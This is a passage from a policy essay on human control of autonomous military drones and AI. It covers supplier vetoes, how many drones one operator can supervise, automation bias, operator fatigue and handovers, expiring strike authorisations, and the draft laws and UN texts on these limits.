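Elected governments have a strong claim to decide on the use of force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question his generals, but neither can dismiss Amodei or Musk. A company also lacks most of the intelligence behind an operation and will not stand trial if the operation goes wrong. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses also creates "operational uncertainty". If the colonel's model might refuse to rank incoming drones, she has to plan as though she did not have it.

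The case for supplier limits is that other checks on a government may be weak or late. The Pentagon writes much of its own policy on autonomous weapons, Congress has not yet put the main rule into law, and courts usually learn of secret operations long afterwards, if at all. A supplier can refuse without asking anyone in the chain of command, and it knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, and other former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

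When a supplier imposes its limits matters more than either side tends to admit. If it states them before signing a contract, the government can buy elsewhere and commanders can plan around the limits. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The democratic objection is much stronger against a supplier that cuts off a unit under fire than against a published condition of sale, because the supplier is then making a decision about soldiers' lives that nobody chose it to make.

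Congress could also make some of these decisions instead of leaving them to the Pentagon and its suppliers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that before the Pentagon awards a contract, AI systems must meet standards for robustness and oversight and come with a document listing known failures and appropriate uses. Commanders would then learn of a model's weaknesses from that document instead of a contract dispute. The proposal would not stop a government from using a reliable system for a bad purpose.

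A supplier's veto limits what commanders can do alone, but it also concentrates power in the supplier. Suppose ten colonels, each commanding a base, rely on the same model. If the supplier can block an attack, neither a colonel nor the president who commands all ten can use the model to carry it out without the supplier's cooperation. The president cannot dismiss the people who run the supplier, although he can punish the company, as Anthropic found. But the supplier can also stop all ten bases at once, which no colonel can do. Buying from several suppliers would weaken that hold, but it would take more money and training.

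Contracts that permit any lawful use remove the supplier's open veto, but the supplier can still shape the model in training. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable company gives that power to a different supplier without reducing it.

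## How many machines can one person command?

Someone at the base has to supervise the drones, whichever company supplies the software, and the colonel's sergeant has 50 of them. Armies use the term span of control for the number of people or machines one person directs at once. A general can command thousands of soldiers because she directs only a handful of officers, who direct others, and because each soldier can tell whether the man in front of him is surrendering. Drones cannot share the work in that way. The number of drones the sergeant can supervise depends mostly on how much he has to decide about each one.

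### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can effectively control "fan-out." They estimate it from two measurements, which *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) helped introduce. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level.

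Suppose each drone can fly unattended for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of the sergeant's attention. Once he has dealt with the first drone, he has 90 seconds before it needs him again. That is enough for nine more drones at ten seconds each, so he can run ten in all:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 90 / 10 + 1 = 10

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that this assumes a perfect operator. The drones must need help one at a time, the sergeant must never sit idle while one of them needs him, and he must always turn to the right one. In practice, two drones will sometimes need him at once, and he will sometimes fail to notice that a drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time a drone spends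 waiting to the interaction time. With ten seconds of waiting, the estimate becomes:

fan-out = 90 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 5.5

The sergeant can't run half a drone, so his limit is five. The table shows how much the answer depends on the three inputs.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 10 seconds | none | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 |
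| 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 90 seconds | 30 seconds | none | 4 |
| 300 seconds | 10 seconds | none | 31 |
| 300 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 16 |

These are upper limits. An operator with ten drones in the first row would be busy every second, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The sergeant would reach 70% with seven drones on the same figures, even if none of them had to wait. Fatigue would probably lower the number of drones the sergeant could handle further over a long shift.

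Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each operator supervised four drones that already had routes and targets. The operators watched the drones' progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired the weapons by hand. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. Even with a highly automated system that left only the exceptions to the operator, the predicted capacity fell by 36%. Because every operator had exactly four drones, Cummings and Mitchell calculated the limit from measured delays rather than testing it directly. In earlier simulations reviewed in the paper, people controlled up to twelve aircraft or eight ground vehicles.

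Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can operate alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and finds that the two most common older models overestimate fan-out. A sergeant who distrusts his drones will check them too often and manage fewer. If he trusts them too much, he will seem to manage more until one of them makes an error, such as straying over a road.

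### Why swarms escape the formula

The formula assumes that the operator attends to machines one by one. With a swarm, he gives an order to a whole group and software divides the work among its members. Telling 40 drones to search the north side of the base takes no longer than telling four, so the limit becomes how many groups and events he can follow rather than the number of drones.

A sergeant who commands many machines at once gives up judging each one, and the coordinating software may choose the targets. If he sends 40 drones against 40 objects with one command, he has made only one decision. One decision may be enough if the only things in the sky are enemy drones, but it does not protect a helicopter flying among them.

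Even watching a swarm gets harder as it grows. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next and rose when it shrank by eight. Changes of two drones made little difference to accuracy, but after a small reduction, viewers tended to find the task harder than if the swarm had been that size all along, as if the earlier effort had worn off slowly.

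Hunt and colleagues consider a single swarm size for everybody impractical, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. Their viewers did not choose targets, and in practice software could usually report a missing drone. The results still suggest that if the colonel wants to reinforce her drones at 02:00, she should send up the extra ones a few at a time.

### The OFFSET trials

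The best public evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its final field exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker report on one of the two teams in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), and their answer is an emphatic yes.

The team's supervisor wore a virtual reality headset and worked in a room out of sight of the vehicles. He loaded a mission plan and then added "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software picked nearby drones or wheeled robots with the right equipment, and the vehicles found their own way. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it slightly.

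On the main days of the trial, the supervisor had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that he commanded in the same way. An algorithm estimated his workload every five seconds from sensor readings of his heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were above the threshold for overload. The share was higher when he was busiest, at nearly 8% on the day the team launched every working vehicle for visitors.

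Only two people served as supervisors, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. A newly trained sergeant might do much worse. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used a model to estimate the visual workload, although much of the job was visual. The two supervisors shared command of the biggest swarm, which had 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones. Other team members watched for accidents, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the orders, so a ratio of one supervisor to 100 robots does not mean that one person could field 100 robots without help.

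The robots could also recognise the enemy easily, because printed tags around the town stood for fighters, civilians, bombs and clues. A robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to work out whether a person was a fighter or a civilian. The trial is good evidence that one expert can move about 100 robots through a town and complete a mission, but it did not test whether he could judge 100 attacks.

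### Chinese claims and Ukrainian practice

Reports in 2026 of one Chinese soldier controlling 200 drones come from a programme that the state broadcaster CCTV aired on 20 January. It showed a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), CCTV claimed that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. The drones divided scouting, distraction and attack among themselves, and an algorithm let them keep searching an area despite jamming. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) give the same account of the broadcast in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter.

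CETC, a Chinese state company, makes a smaller claim, that one person can control 96 drones with its technology, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). In March, state media showed the company's Atlas swarm system going from reconnaissance to a strike, according to EurAsian Times (2026). CETC's engineers also say the drones can complete a mission together without any signal. If so, the person has no control over the drones while they fly without one.

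One person could plausibly launch and direct either number of drones as a group, since OFFSET came close to both numbers with cheap equipment five years ago. But the numbers come from the people who built the systems, and the published accounts include no error rate or description of what the operator decided once the drones were in the air. The CCTV footage also showed several researchers monitoring the drones, so the single soldier may have had help. Neither demonstration shows that an ordinary Chinese unit works at these ratios.

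Ratios in combat have been far lower. CSIS found that a strike with one small piloted drone usually takes three to six people. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that used software from Swarmer to coordinate attacks, typically with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. A crew of three ran the operation, which would have needed nine people without the software. That is still about one drone per person on a typical mission, though Ukraine's ratio may have improved since.

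The United States is trying to make orders quicker to give. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for a drone swarm, according to Bloomberg. Speech would shorten interaction time, because the sergeant could say where he wanted the drones instead of clicking through menus, but he would still need as much time to look at what they had found. Spoken orders are also easy to misunderstand. "Clear the road" could mean reporting obstacles or destroying every vehicle on it, so the software should state its interpretation and wait for him to confirm it, which would use up some of the time saved.

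### When the supervisor only agrees

Even an operator who supervises only one machine may fail to stop a bad attack. Operators often accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, its software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile. The operator had less than ten seconds to react, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the missile he fired killed both crew members. The Army then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person had to take a deliberate step before the system could fire.

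That step failed within about two weeks. When another false missile track appeared, a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused it to fire, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot, wrote that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

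The two accidents had different causes. The operator who fired on the Tornado trusted a wrong classification and had almost no time to question it, so more time might have helped him. The tactical director misunderstood what his command would do, and he could have made the same mistake even with an hour to decide. He needed better training and controls that made the consequence obvious, as the Pentagon's weapons directive now requires.

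In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an answer, some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence and how the AI was described also affected the results.

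The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so trained soldiers may behave differently. But if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on the colonel's drones could make a sergeant worse at supervising them, because he might learn enough to trust the software but not enough to know when it fails. The course would need to include many cases in which the software was wrong.

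The most serious allegation of automatic approval concerns the 20-second checks on people marked by Israel's Lavender system, which often went no further than confirming that the target was a man. Six intelligence officers described the checks in interviews published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. One said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army approved its wide use after a review of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time.

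The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The reply describes the army's rules, while the officers described what they did, so some officers may have ignored the rules under pressure. But the two sides disagree about what the software was for. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would help settle the matter, but the army has not published any. If the 90% figure is right, an officer who approved 100 names without really checking them would have approved about ten wrong ones. An officer who rejected almost nobody was therefore probably not checking, however long he took.

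### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human supervisor have five seconds to make a decision before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The group bases the number on research about how quickly people grasp a situation. It argues that people need roughly three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. In a 2017 driving study the group cites, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between one and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct where the cars had been. Their answers improved little after seven to 12 seconds, but judging the other cars'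 speeds took 20 seconds or more.

A sergeant who sees a shape on a radar screen has a harder task than a driver. Both have to know where an object is and how it is moving, but the sergeant also has to know what it is and whether he may destroy it. In the earlier example he needed six seconds to stop an attack on a helicopter, so a five-second window would have been a second too short. The proposal itself acknowledges that operators cannot process and override a recommendation in engagements lasting ten seconds or less.

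An operator who already knows the situation may need only a few seconds to decide. If he has followed one object for two minutes, he can probably confirm or reject an attack on it in five seconds. A law could account for this by measuring decision time from when the operator has seen the target and the reasons for attacking it, rather than from when the software selects the target.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the five seconds run out. If the weapon then fires without approval, the operator is only on the loop, and a distracted sergeant permits the attack by doing nothing. The group says it wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which implies that the weapon should wait for approval. In that case the time limit matters less, because the sergeant can take as long as he likes.

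Waiting for approval can also be dangerous when there are many targets. Suppose 20 enemy drones come within five kilometres of the fence at once, and the sergeant needs six seconds to approve an attack on each. Approving all 20 attacks would take two minutes, by which time drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour would have reached the fence. He could approve attacks on several drones at once, but then he would not look at each one. The exemption for urgent defence is meant for such cases, but it would probably also cover the Patriot, whose accidents are the group's main evidence for the rule.

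The five-second minimum is therefore most useful for attacks in which a few seconds make little military difference, such as a drone circling over a parked truck. Even there, the waiver could weaken it, because the colonel has little reason to refuse one during a busy week if she can grant it herself and Congress is only notified. The minimum would exclude the fastest designs, which give a person no chance to think about the target, but it would not ensure that anyone uses the five seconds to do so.

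### Smaller headquarters

AI could also let a commander control more machines by replacing some of the people who work between her and them. A headquarters staff gathers intelligence, drafts plans, checks supplies and passes on orders. AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, can already do parts of this work.

Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, by an Army reserve officer who led a CSIS study of the subject, argues that military staffs still resemble Napoleon's but have grown so large that coordination slows them down. Their size also makes them easier to find, and in Ukraine, artillery, missiles and drones have destroyed many Russian command posts that stayed in one place. A few officers with AI agents could move more often and compare more plans, because they would spend less time on slides and routine updates.

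The CSIS team tested several staff designs on three imagined Chinese operations against Taiwan: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and a landing. In the best design, officers and AI agents continuously revised the plan and gave the commander a set of options. The article reports that this design beat the others in all three cases but gives no scores. The test used planning problems rather than a real headquarters under attack, so the result is enough to justify trying the design in an exercise.

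There is better evidence that AI speeds up operations. The US military used it to help strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. Many people shared the work, so the figure does not show how long anyone considered a particular target. A faster pace also need not mean less thought. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command until 2019, said that his analysts often left information unused because there were too few of them. Software that sorted this information could have given them more evidence to weigh.

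A commander with a smaller staff can also hear less disagreement. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that poorly integrated AI tools can narrow how commanders see a situation and reduce the options they consider. It predicts that junior leaders will follow the software's advice without much scrutiny when time is short. But the paper also says AI could help officers who are used to acting on their own initiative, as long as they can still overrule it.

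Suppose the colonel once had twelve people on her planning staff and now has three, with agents doing the rest. One of the nine who left used to talk to the local hospital and knew that its helicopter often flew past the base after midnight. If nobody entered that in a database, the agents will not mention it. Another was a lawyer who objected to the search area at every meeting, a warning the colonel no longer gets.

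The staff could also instruct an AI agent to criticize every plan, and the Defense One article predicts that headquarters will use AI for more of this work. But an agent built on the same model as the planner may miss the same flaws, and whoever administers the system can instruct it to stop objecting. An officer can refuse an unlawful order, report it to someone outside the chain of command and testify about it years later. Cutting staff leaves fewer people who can do this, which would matter even more if a commander wanted to use the force for her own ends. A headquarters that replaces most of its planners should therefore keep its lawyer and intelligence officer, and record their objections before the colonel signs the launch order.

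## How long may one operator, or one authorisation, stay in force?

Even with a manageable number of drones, the sergeant will watch them less well as the night goes on. By 03:00, the airspace may also differ from what the colonel had in mind when she ordered the launch at 22:00. Psychologists have studied long watches since the 1940s, but nobody appears to have tested how long an authorisation for autonomous weapons should last.

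### How quickly attention declines

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test using a blank clock face with a single hand that moved in small, equal steps. Occasionally the hand jumped twice as far, and the viewer had to report it.

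Mackworth found that viewers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on the workload of tank crews. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Mackworth also found that breaks and feedback helped his viewers.

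People on watch often see as well at the end of a shift as at the beginning, but they need to be surer before they report something, perhaps because they have learned how rarely anything happens. A sergeant who has seen nothing but enemy drones for three hours may notice the odd shape of a helicopter and assume it is another drone. Replacing him with a rested colleague might not help much if the colleague has also never seen a helicopter on that screen.

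Training might help more. According to the same chapter, people who first practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals were rare. The sergeant's course should therefore include many more helicopters than he will meet on duty. A warning he can both see and hear would also work better than one on the screen alone.

The half-hour figure does not apply to every kind of watch. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. A drone console that sounds an alarm is also very different from a silent clock. Mackworth's results therefore cannot be used to decide when the sergeant should go off duty, though they do suggest that his performance will decline long before he feels tired.

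### Boredom and fatigue in drone crews

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and her colleagues had 30 people supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours, with very little to do. On average, they were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer concentrated on the task, but some of the next best spent about a third of their time on things like phones, books and snacks.

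So a distracted operator can still do well, at least when the vehicles mostly run on their own and a short delay does little harm. But the sergeant may have only seconds to save a helicopter, and a glance at his phone could take that long. Giving him other useful work at the console, such as checking batteries, might keep him alert without taking his eyes off the screen.

Military drone crews, by contrast, have had too much work. In 2008 Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed crews who worked rotating shifts operating the Predator, an armed American drone. About 40% said there was at least a moderate chance that they would fall asleep at the controls. The squadron had already changed its shift schedule after an earlier survey, but fatigue had not clearly improved.

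A 2011 US Air Force study found that 46% of pilots of the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, reported high operational stress, and more than a quarter showed signs of burnout. The pilots mainly blamed long hours and frequent shift changes, which resulted from a staff shortage. The findings are self-reported and do not show how many errors fatigue caused, and the Air Force has since changed its staffing. But they suggest that switching between day and night work does harm beyond that of long hours, so a commander who wants shorter watches needs more operators on stable schedules.

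The Air Force's general flight rules have allowed drone crews a duty period of up to 12 hours, after at least 12 hours off with time for eight hours of sleep. The duty period includes briefings, so it is longer than the time at the controls. Britain's rules for air traffic controllers limit time at the post more strictly, requiring breaks totalling at least 30 minutes for every two hours of duty. The colonel could adopt a similar rule for her sergeants, though it would be based on experience with a different job.

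### Handing over the controls

Each change of operator gives the drones a more rested supervisor who knows less about what has happened that night. Suppose a sergeant stops an attack at 23:50 because he recognises a hospital helicopter on its way to collect a patient. The console records that the attack was cancelled, but not why. His shift ends at midnight, and at 00:20 the helicopter comes back over the fence with its radio switched to another channel. His successor, who doesn't know about the helicopter, sees only an unidentified object approaching the base.

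A careful handover would take about 15 minutes:

1. The incoming operator reads the log and the authorisation, including the time when it expires.
2. He watches the screen beside his colleague without touching the controls.
3. The outgoing operator explains what the drones are doing, what is broken, and which objects he has decided not to attack and why.
4. The newcomer repeats the main points, and his colleague corrects him.
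5. They transfer control, and the newcomer checks that his own login and stop command work.
6. The outgoing operator stays for a few minutes in case something puzzling appears.

During the fifth step, each operator may think the other is in charge, so the drones should not start any new attacks except against something about to hit the base.

The transfer can go wrong even when the operator stays the same. In April 2006, a pilot was flying an unarmed Predator B for US Customs and Border Protection when his console froze. He moved to a second console, where a lever was in the position that cut off the fuel. The engine shut down, and the drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Investigators blamed his failure to follow the checklist for switching consoles.

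The best evidence that a set handover procedure helps comes from medicine. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine children's hospitals that had taught doctors a standard way to hand over patients. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. The comparison with military handovers is also imperfect, because a sergeant hands over an air picture that changes from minute to minute rather than a list of named patients.

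To see how shift length matters, suppose the colonel's drones fly for 12 hours under one of two plans. The first uses two operators for six hours each, and the second uses six operators for two hours each. Assume that an operator notices 85% of important events in the first half hour and 75% after that, roughly the drop Mackworth found, and that each handover passes on 95% of what the outgoing operator knows.

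| | Two operators | Six operators |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the controls, each | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Handovers | 1 | 5 |
| Half hours with a fresh operator | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Average share of events noticed | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| Share of the first operator's knowledge left at the end | 95% | 77% |

Six operators working two-hour watches notice only slightly more than two operators would, because most of each watch still falls after the initial decline in attention. Each extra handover adds half an hour in which the operator notices ten percentage points more. That gain disappears if the new operator notices 30 points less during the first ten minutes because he does not yet know the situation. Together, the handovers also lose almost a quarter of what the first operator knew, unless someone wrote it down.

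Sleepiness, which the table leaves out, is probably the better reason to avoid six-hour watches, since Mackworth's test lasted only two hours. The colonel could also have two operators swap every half hour. On these assumptions they would notice 85% of events all night, and each would return before the situation had changed much. But both would have to stay awake for 12 hours, and they would swap 23 times. If the base uses two consoles at once, she should at least avoid changing both operators at the same time.

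### Permissions that expire

Changing operators does not make an old order safer. If the colonel's launch order rests on a flight schedule that changed at 01:00, even a rested, attentive sergeant may carry out the wrong order. An expiry time on the authorisation forces somebody to review the order.

In the simplest design, each drone stores the end time and checks its clock before every attack. After 04:00 it may still fly and report, but the software will not let it fire unless it has received a valid message from the colonel with a new end time. The message carries a digital signature, a code that lets the drone confirm who sent it.

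Computer scientists call such a temporary permission a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way for computers to share files safely even if one of them loses its connection. The advantage for weapons is that the permission ends without anyone having to contact the drone.

The length of an authorisation limits how long drones can stay armed after they lose contact. If the link fails at 22:10 and the authorisation lasts until 04:00, the drones can keep attacking for five hours and 50 minutes. If it lasts only 15 minutes, they can attack for at most 15 minutes after the link fails. But a six-hour mission then needs 23 renewals, and the colonel will soon approve them without thinking.

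She could avoid this by separating two checks. A ground station would automatically confirm every few minutes that the link still works, and a person would review the authorisation every two hours. The automatic signal would show only that the sergeant could intervene, so it should not extend the authorisation past two hours. At each review, the colonel or her deputy would look at changes in air traffic, weather, errors made so far and the enemy's behaviour. She would have to enter a new end time herself, or the mission would end. A force would need to test this proposal in exercises to find out whether commanders really reconsider the authorisation.

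A time limit is also easier for a drone to enforce than an area limit. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a second in six hours without any outside signal. A drone that relies on satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its permitted area if an enemy jams or falsifies the signal. It should therefore stop attacking once it can no longer determine its position accurately enough to confirm that it is inside the area, even if the time limit has not expired.

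### What existing rules and proposals say

The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons set a time limit of sorts, calling for them to complete attacks in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. Scharre (2023) notes in a commentary that the 2023 edition added a geographic limit but requires only "sufficient confidence" that weapons will stay within their limits, whereas the 2012 text said "ensure".

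Neither edition specifies how long the period may be. Both refer to completing "engagements" but do not define the word. If an engagement begins when the drone picks a target, the clause limits how long the drone may chase that target but not how long it may search for one.

The Department of Defense's 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets once communications failed. The 2023 edition has no such clause, but it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene even after a failure. If jamming takes away the sergeant's only way to stop her drones, they arguably lose their exemption from senior review unless they stop by themselves.

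The HALO Act, Senator Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate, would restore the rule on lost contact and extend it to autonomous weapons. Without a working link, a weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The bill would also bar a weapon from extending its own time limit, area or list of targets without explicit human permission.

But the lost-contact clause covers "general classes" of targets as well as individual targets and specific groups. Read literally, it lets a weapon keep attacking if an operator selected a class before contact was lost. The sergeant could select "uncrewed aircraft within five kilometres" at 22:00, and the drones could attack that class all night without a link. An autonomous weapon nearly always starts with a general class of targets, so the clause might forbid very little. The drafters could fix this by allowing attacks after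 lost contact only on individual targets or specific groups that an operator had selected.

The UN expert group's 2023 report said that states should limit the duration and scope of operations with these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), added limits on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself and called for a defined perimeter. It also said that states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Under that wording, a weapon that people could switch off by radio might not need a way to end its own mission.

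The experts reworked the text before they adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that references to predictability and reliability disappeared. The result is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye telling the meeting that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control, and that it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand.

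The International Committee of the Red Cross would go further. Since 2021 it has called for limits on duration, area and scale that let a person exercise judgment over a specific attack, and for supervision and timely deactivation. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that after the November 2026 review conference, the committee again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

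| | Time and area | After lost contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Weapon completes attacks within the intended time and area, or stops or asks the operator | No separate rule |
| HALO Act | Set time, area and targets, which the weapon may not extend itself | No attacks on targets an operator has not selected, though a class may count as selected |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Limits on duration, area, target types and number of attacks | Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to end its own operation |
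| Red Cross | Limits tight enough for human judgment about a specific attack | Timely human intervention and deactivation; no separate rule for a broken link |

None of these texts sets a time limit in hours. A single limit would suit few weapons, because a naval gun may need minutes and an underwater drone weeks. But governments could set a maximum for each type of weapon and require a more senior officer to approve anything longer. The Red Cross position implies that a commander must be able to foresee the attacks her order covers, so the maximum should be shorter in places where civilians come and go.

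Views similarly differ on how often a person must be able to intervene. JURIST cites a survey by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund, who found that some contributors ask only for "sufficient time" to intervene, while others want intervention to be possible at any moment. Because radio links can be jammed, no weapon that depends on radio can meet the stricter requirement.

### Mines that switch themselves off

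Treaties have previously limited how long weapons may stay active after humans lose control of them. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within one hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A drone's lost-link timer works similarly, starting when control is lost rather than at a fixed time.

Amended Protocol II (1996) covers land mines and is part of the convention under which the UN holds talks on autonomous weapons. It limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft can stay active. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inoperable when, for example, its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

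If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain unexploded after the first month, but the backup must disable 99% of these, so that no more than ten still work after four months. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and gives no percentages. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, though several European states have recently left it.

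Mines also show that a design standard does not guarantee the same results in the field. The United States used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. A contractor who cleared one sector in Kuwait later reported finding nearly 2,000 that had not destroyed themselves, according to the Government Accountability Office. An expiry function for drones would need tests in heat, dust and jamming, and someone would have to count the failures afterwards.

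The protocol's percentages would be too loose for the colonel. If 10% of her 50 drones failed to stop at the deadline, five would still be searching for targets after 04:00 and, unlike mines, could move towards a town. She needs a much lower failure rate and a limit in minutes or hours. Drones in flight soon run out of power, which limits how long they can overrun the deadline. But troops in Ukraine also land drones beside roads to save their batteries while waiting for a vehicle. A parked drone that chose its own targets would behave much like a mine, and the American directive excludes mines from its rules but doesn't specify whether such a drone counts as one.

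Ending a drone's flight at its deadline can also be dangerous. If the drone explodes, it may drop fragments on a house, and if it switches off, it leaves a warhead in a field. Returning to base avoids both problems if the drone can still find its way.

### Jamming

The main objection to renewals is that they depend on the radio link, which an enemy will try to jam during an attack. A rule that disarms drones when the signal fails would therefore give the enemy an easy way to disarm them just when the base needs them.

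Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that between 60% and 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major cause, though pilot error, weather and faulty parts also contributed. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that software that steers the drone without a stable link to its pilot raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and the drones with the software may have flown different missions from those without it.

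Even if the gain is smaller, a military has good reason to want it. But much of this software takes over after a pilot has chosen the target, and guides the drone through the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. The evidence therefore supports letting a drone finish an attack that a person has begun, but it is little help in deciding whether a drone should be free to search for new targets during a blackout.

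Ukraine and Russia also use fibre-optic cable to keep a person in control despite jamming. Many of their drones trail a thin glass fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, often over ten kilometres or more. The fibre can snag or break, its weight reduces the payload, and fifty drones circling one base would soon tangle their fibres. But for a few drones attacking in one direction, fibre prevents jamming from cutting the pilot's link without making the drones more autonomous.

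The objection is weaker against an expiry time that the colonel sets before launch, because jamming can block a renewal but cannot lengthen the original permission. If she expects jamming, she can authorise a longer first period, after which the drones stop. She has to estimate that period carefully, because the drones will stop defending the base in the middle of a raid if it is too short, and nobody will be able to correct them for hours if it is too long.

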